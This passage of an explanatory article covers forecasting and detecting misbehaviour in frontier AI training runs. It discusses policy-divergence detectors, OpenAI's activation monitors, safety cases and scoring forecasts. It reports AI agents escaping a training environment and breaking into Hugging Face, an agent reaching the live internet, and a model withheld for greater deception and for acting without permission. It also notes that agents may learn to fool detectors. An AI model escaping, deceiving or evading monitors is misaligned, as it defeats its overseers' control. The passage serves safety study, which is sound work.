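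After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule that staff should pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied behaviour in smaller runs.

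### Detecting a change during training

A limit on a known behaviour won't catch an exploit nobody has thought of. Pan and colleagues, who found phase transitions in simulations of traffic and COVID policy, proposed looking for any unusual change in behaviour. Their detectors compare a new agent's policy with that of a trusted small or medium-sized agent that people have checked.

At regular intervals, a detector takes the situation the new agent is in and compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define for probabilities *P* and *Q* as

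$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

when there is a list of possible actions *a*. It is 0 if the policies agree exactly and 1 if they never choose the same action. For example, if the trusted COVID policy has a 10 percent chance of tightening restrictions on a given day and a 90 percent chance of leaving them alone, and the new policy has these the other way round, the distance is 0.4. The detector then takes either the average distance over the episode or the range, the gap between the largest and smallest distances. Another detector uses the average of a similar measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

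The table compares two of the three detectors by AUROC. The F-1 score combines the share of flagged policies that are bad with the share of bad policies that the detector flags. The last column gives the F-1 score from flagging every policy.

| Simulation and flaw in the reward | Bad policies | AUROC, average Jensen-Shannon | AUROC, range of Hellinger | Best F-1 of the three detectors | F-1 from flagging everything |
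|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the junction | 9 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Merging traffic, speed replaces journey time | 7 of 23 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

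An AUROC of 0.81 means that the detector ranks a bad policy as less suspicious than a good one 19 percent of the time. Every detector had an AUROC below 0.6 in at least one simulation. The F-1 scores are inflated because Pan and colleagues report each detector's score at its best threshold. In one simulation, no detector had a higher F-1 score than flagging every policy would. Even the good results are uncertain because there were so few policies.

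A forecaster would also have to choose the detector before knowing which exploit will appear. In the COVID simulation, the detector that used the range did well, but the one that used the average Jensen-Shannon divergence did worse than guessing. A larger agent may also differ from the trusted one because it found a better honest strategy. If developers add the detector to the reward, the agent may learn to fool it.

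OpenAI's monitors for language models look for suspicious behaviour directly. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token, and other models investigate anything they flag. Help Net Security reports that the monitors use about 20 percent as much compute as the models they monitor. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes two tests of the system. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, when an agent reached the live internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes.

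The replay is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI built the expanded system after the attack and knew what had happened. Two detections also don't show how often the system misses misconduct or raises false alarms. Still, fast detection can limit the damage from a bad forecast. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. OpenAI can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

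### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards.

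A developer could put the whole forecasting procedure into such a document, including the expected behaviour, the evidence from smaller runs and the stopping limits. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of OpenAI's first guidelines. Under these, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set levels that would block further progress. They should also monitor agents live, pause runs automatically after serious alerts and keep records that agents can't alter. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model.

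OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Evidence from one checkpoint may not apply to the next. A safety case therefore still needs a forecast, and is only as strong as that forecast.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Reviews can catch failures that developers didn't predict. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission. The tests succeeded, but they caught the problem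 only after the model had been built.

Outside reviewers could make the evidence more credible. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes OpenAI's agreement to give four organisations access to material such as checkpoints and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine specific claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed from the published reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

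### Scoring the forecast

When the run ends, the forecaster should compare the result with the written forecast, using the same event, opportunities and judge. Changing the definition of cheating after the run can turn a failed forecast into an apparent success. The Brier score works well for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the rate will exceed 2 percent. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

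One run is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a careless forecast can be lucky, but several runs can reveal overconfidence. If a laboratory's 95 percent ranges miss in 5 of 20 independent runs, they are almost certainly too narrow, because well-calibrated ranges would miss that often only about 0.3 percent of the time. Few laboratories will do 20 frontier runs, but they can practise on cheaper ones by hiding the larger models' results from the forecaster, as researchers did when they tested score predictions in StarPilot and Craftax. The record should also include runs that the laboratory stops early, because scoring only finished runs would leave out many of the cases in which the agent behaved worse than expected.
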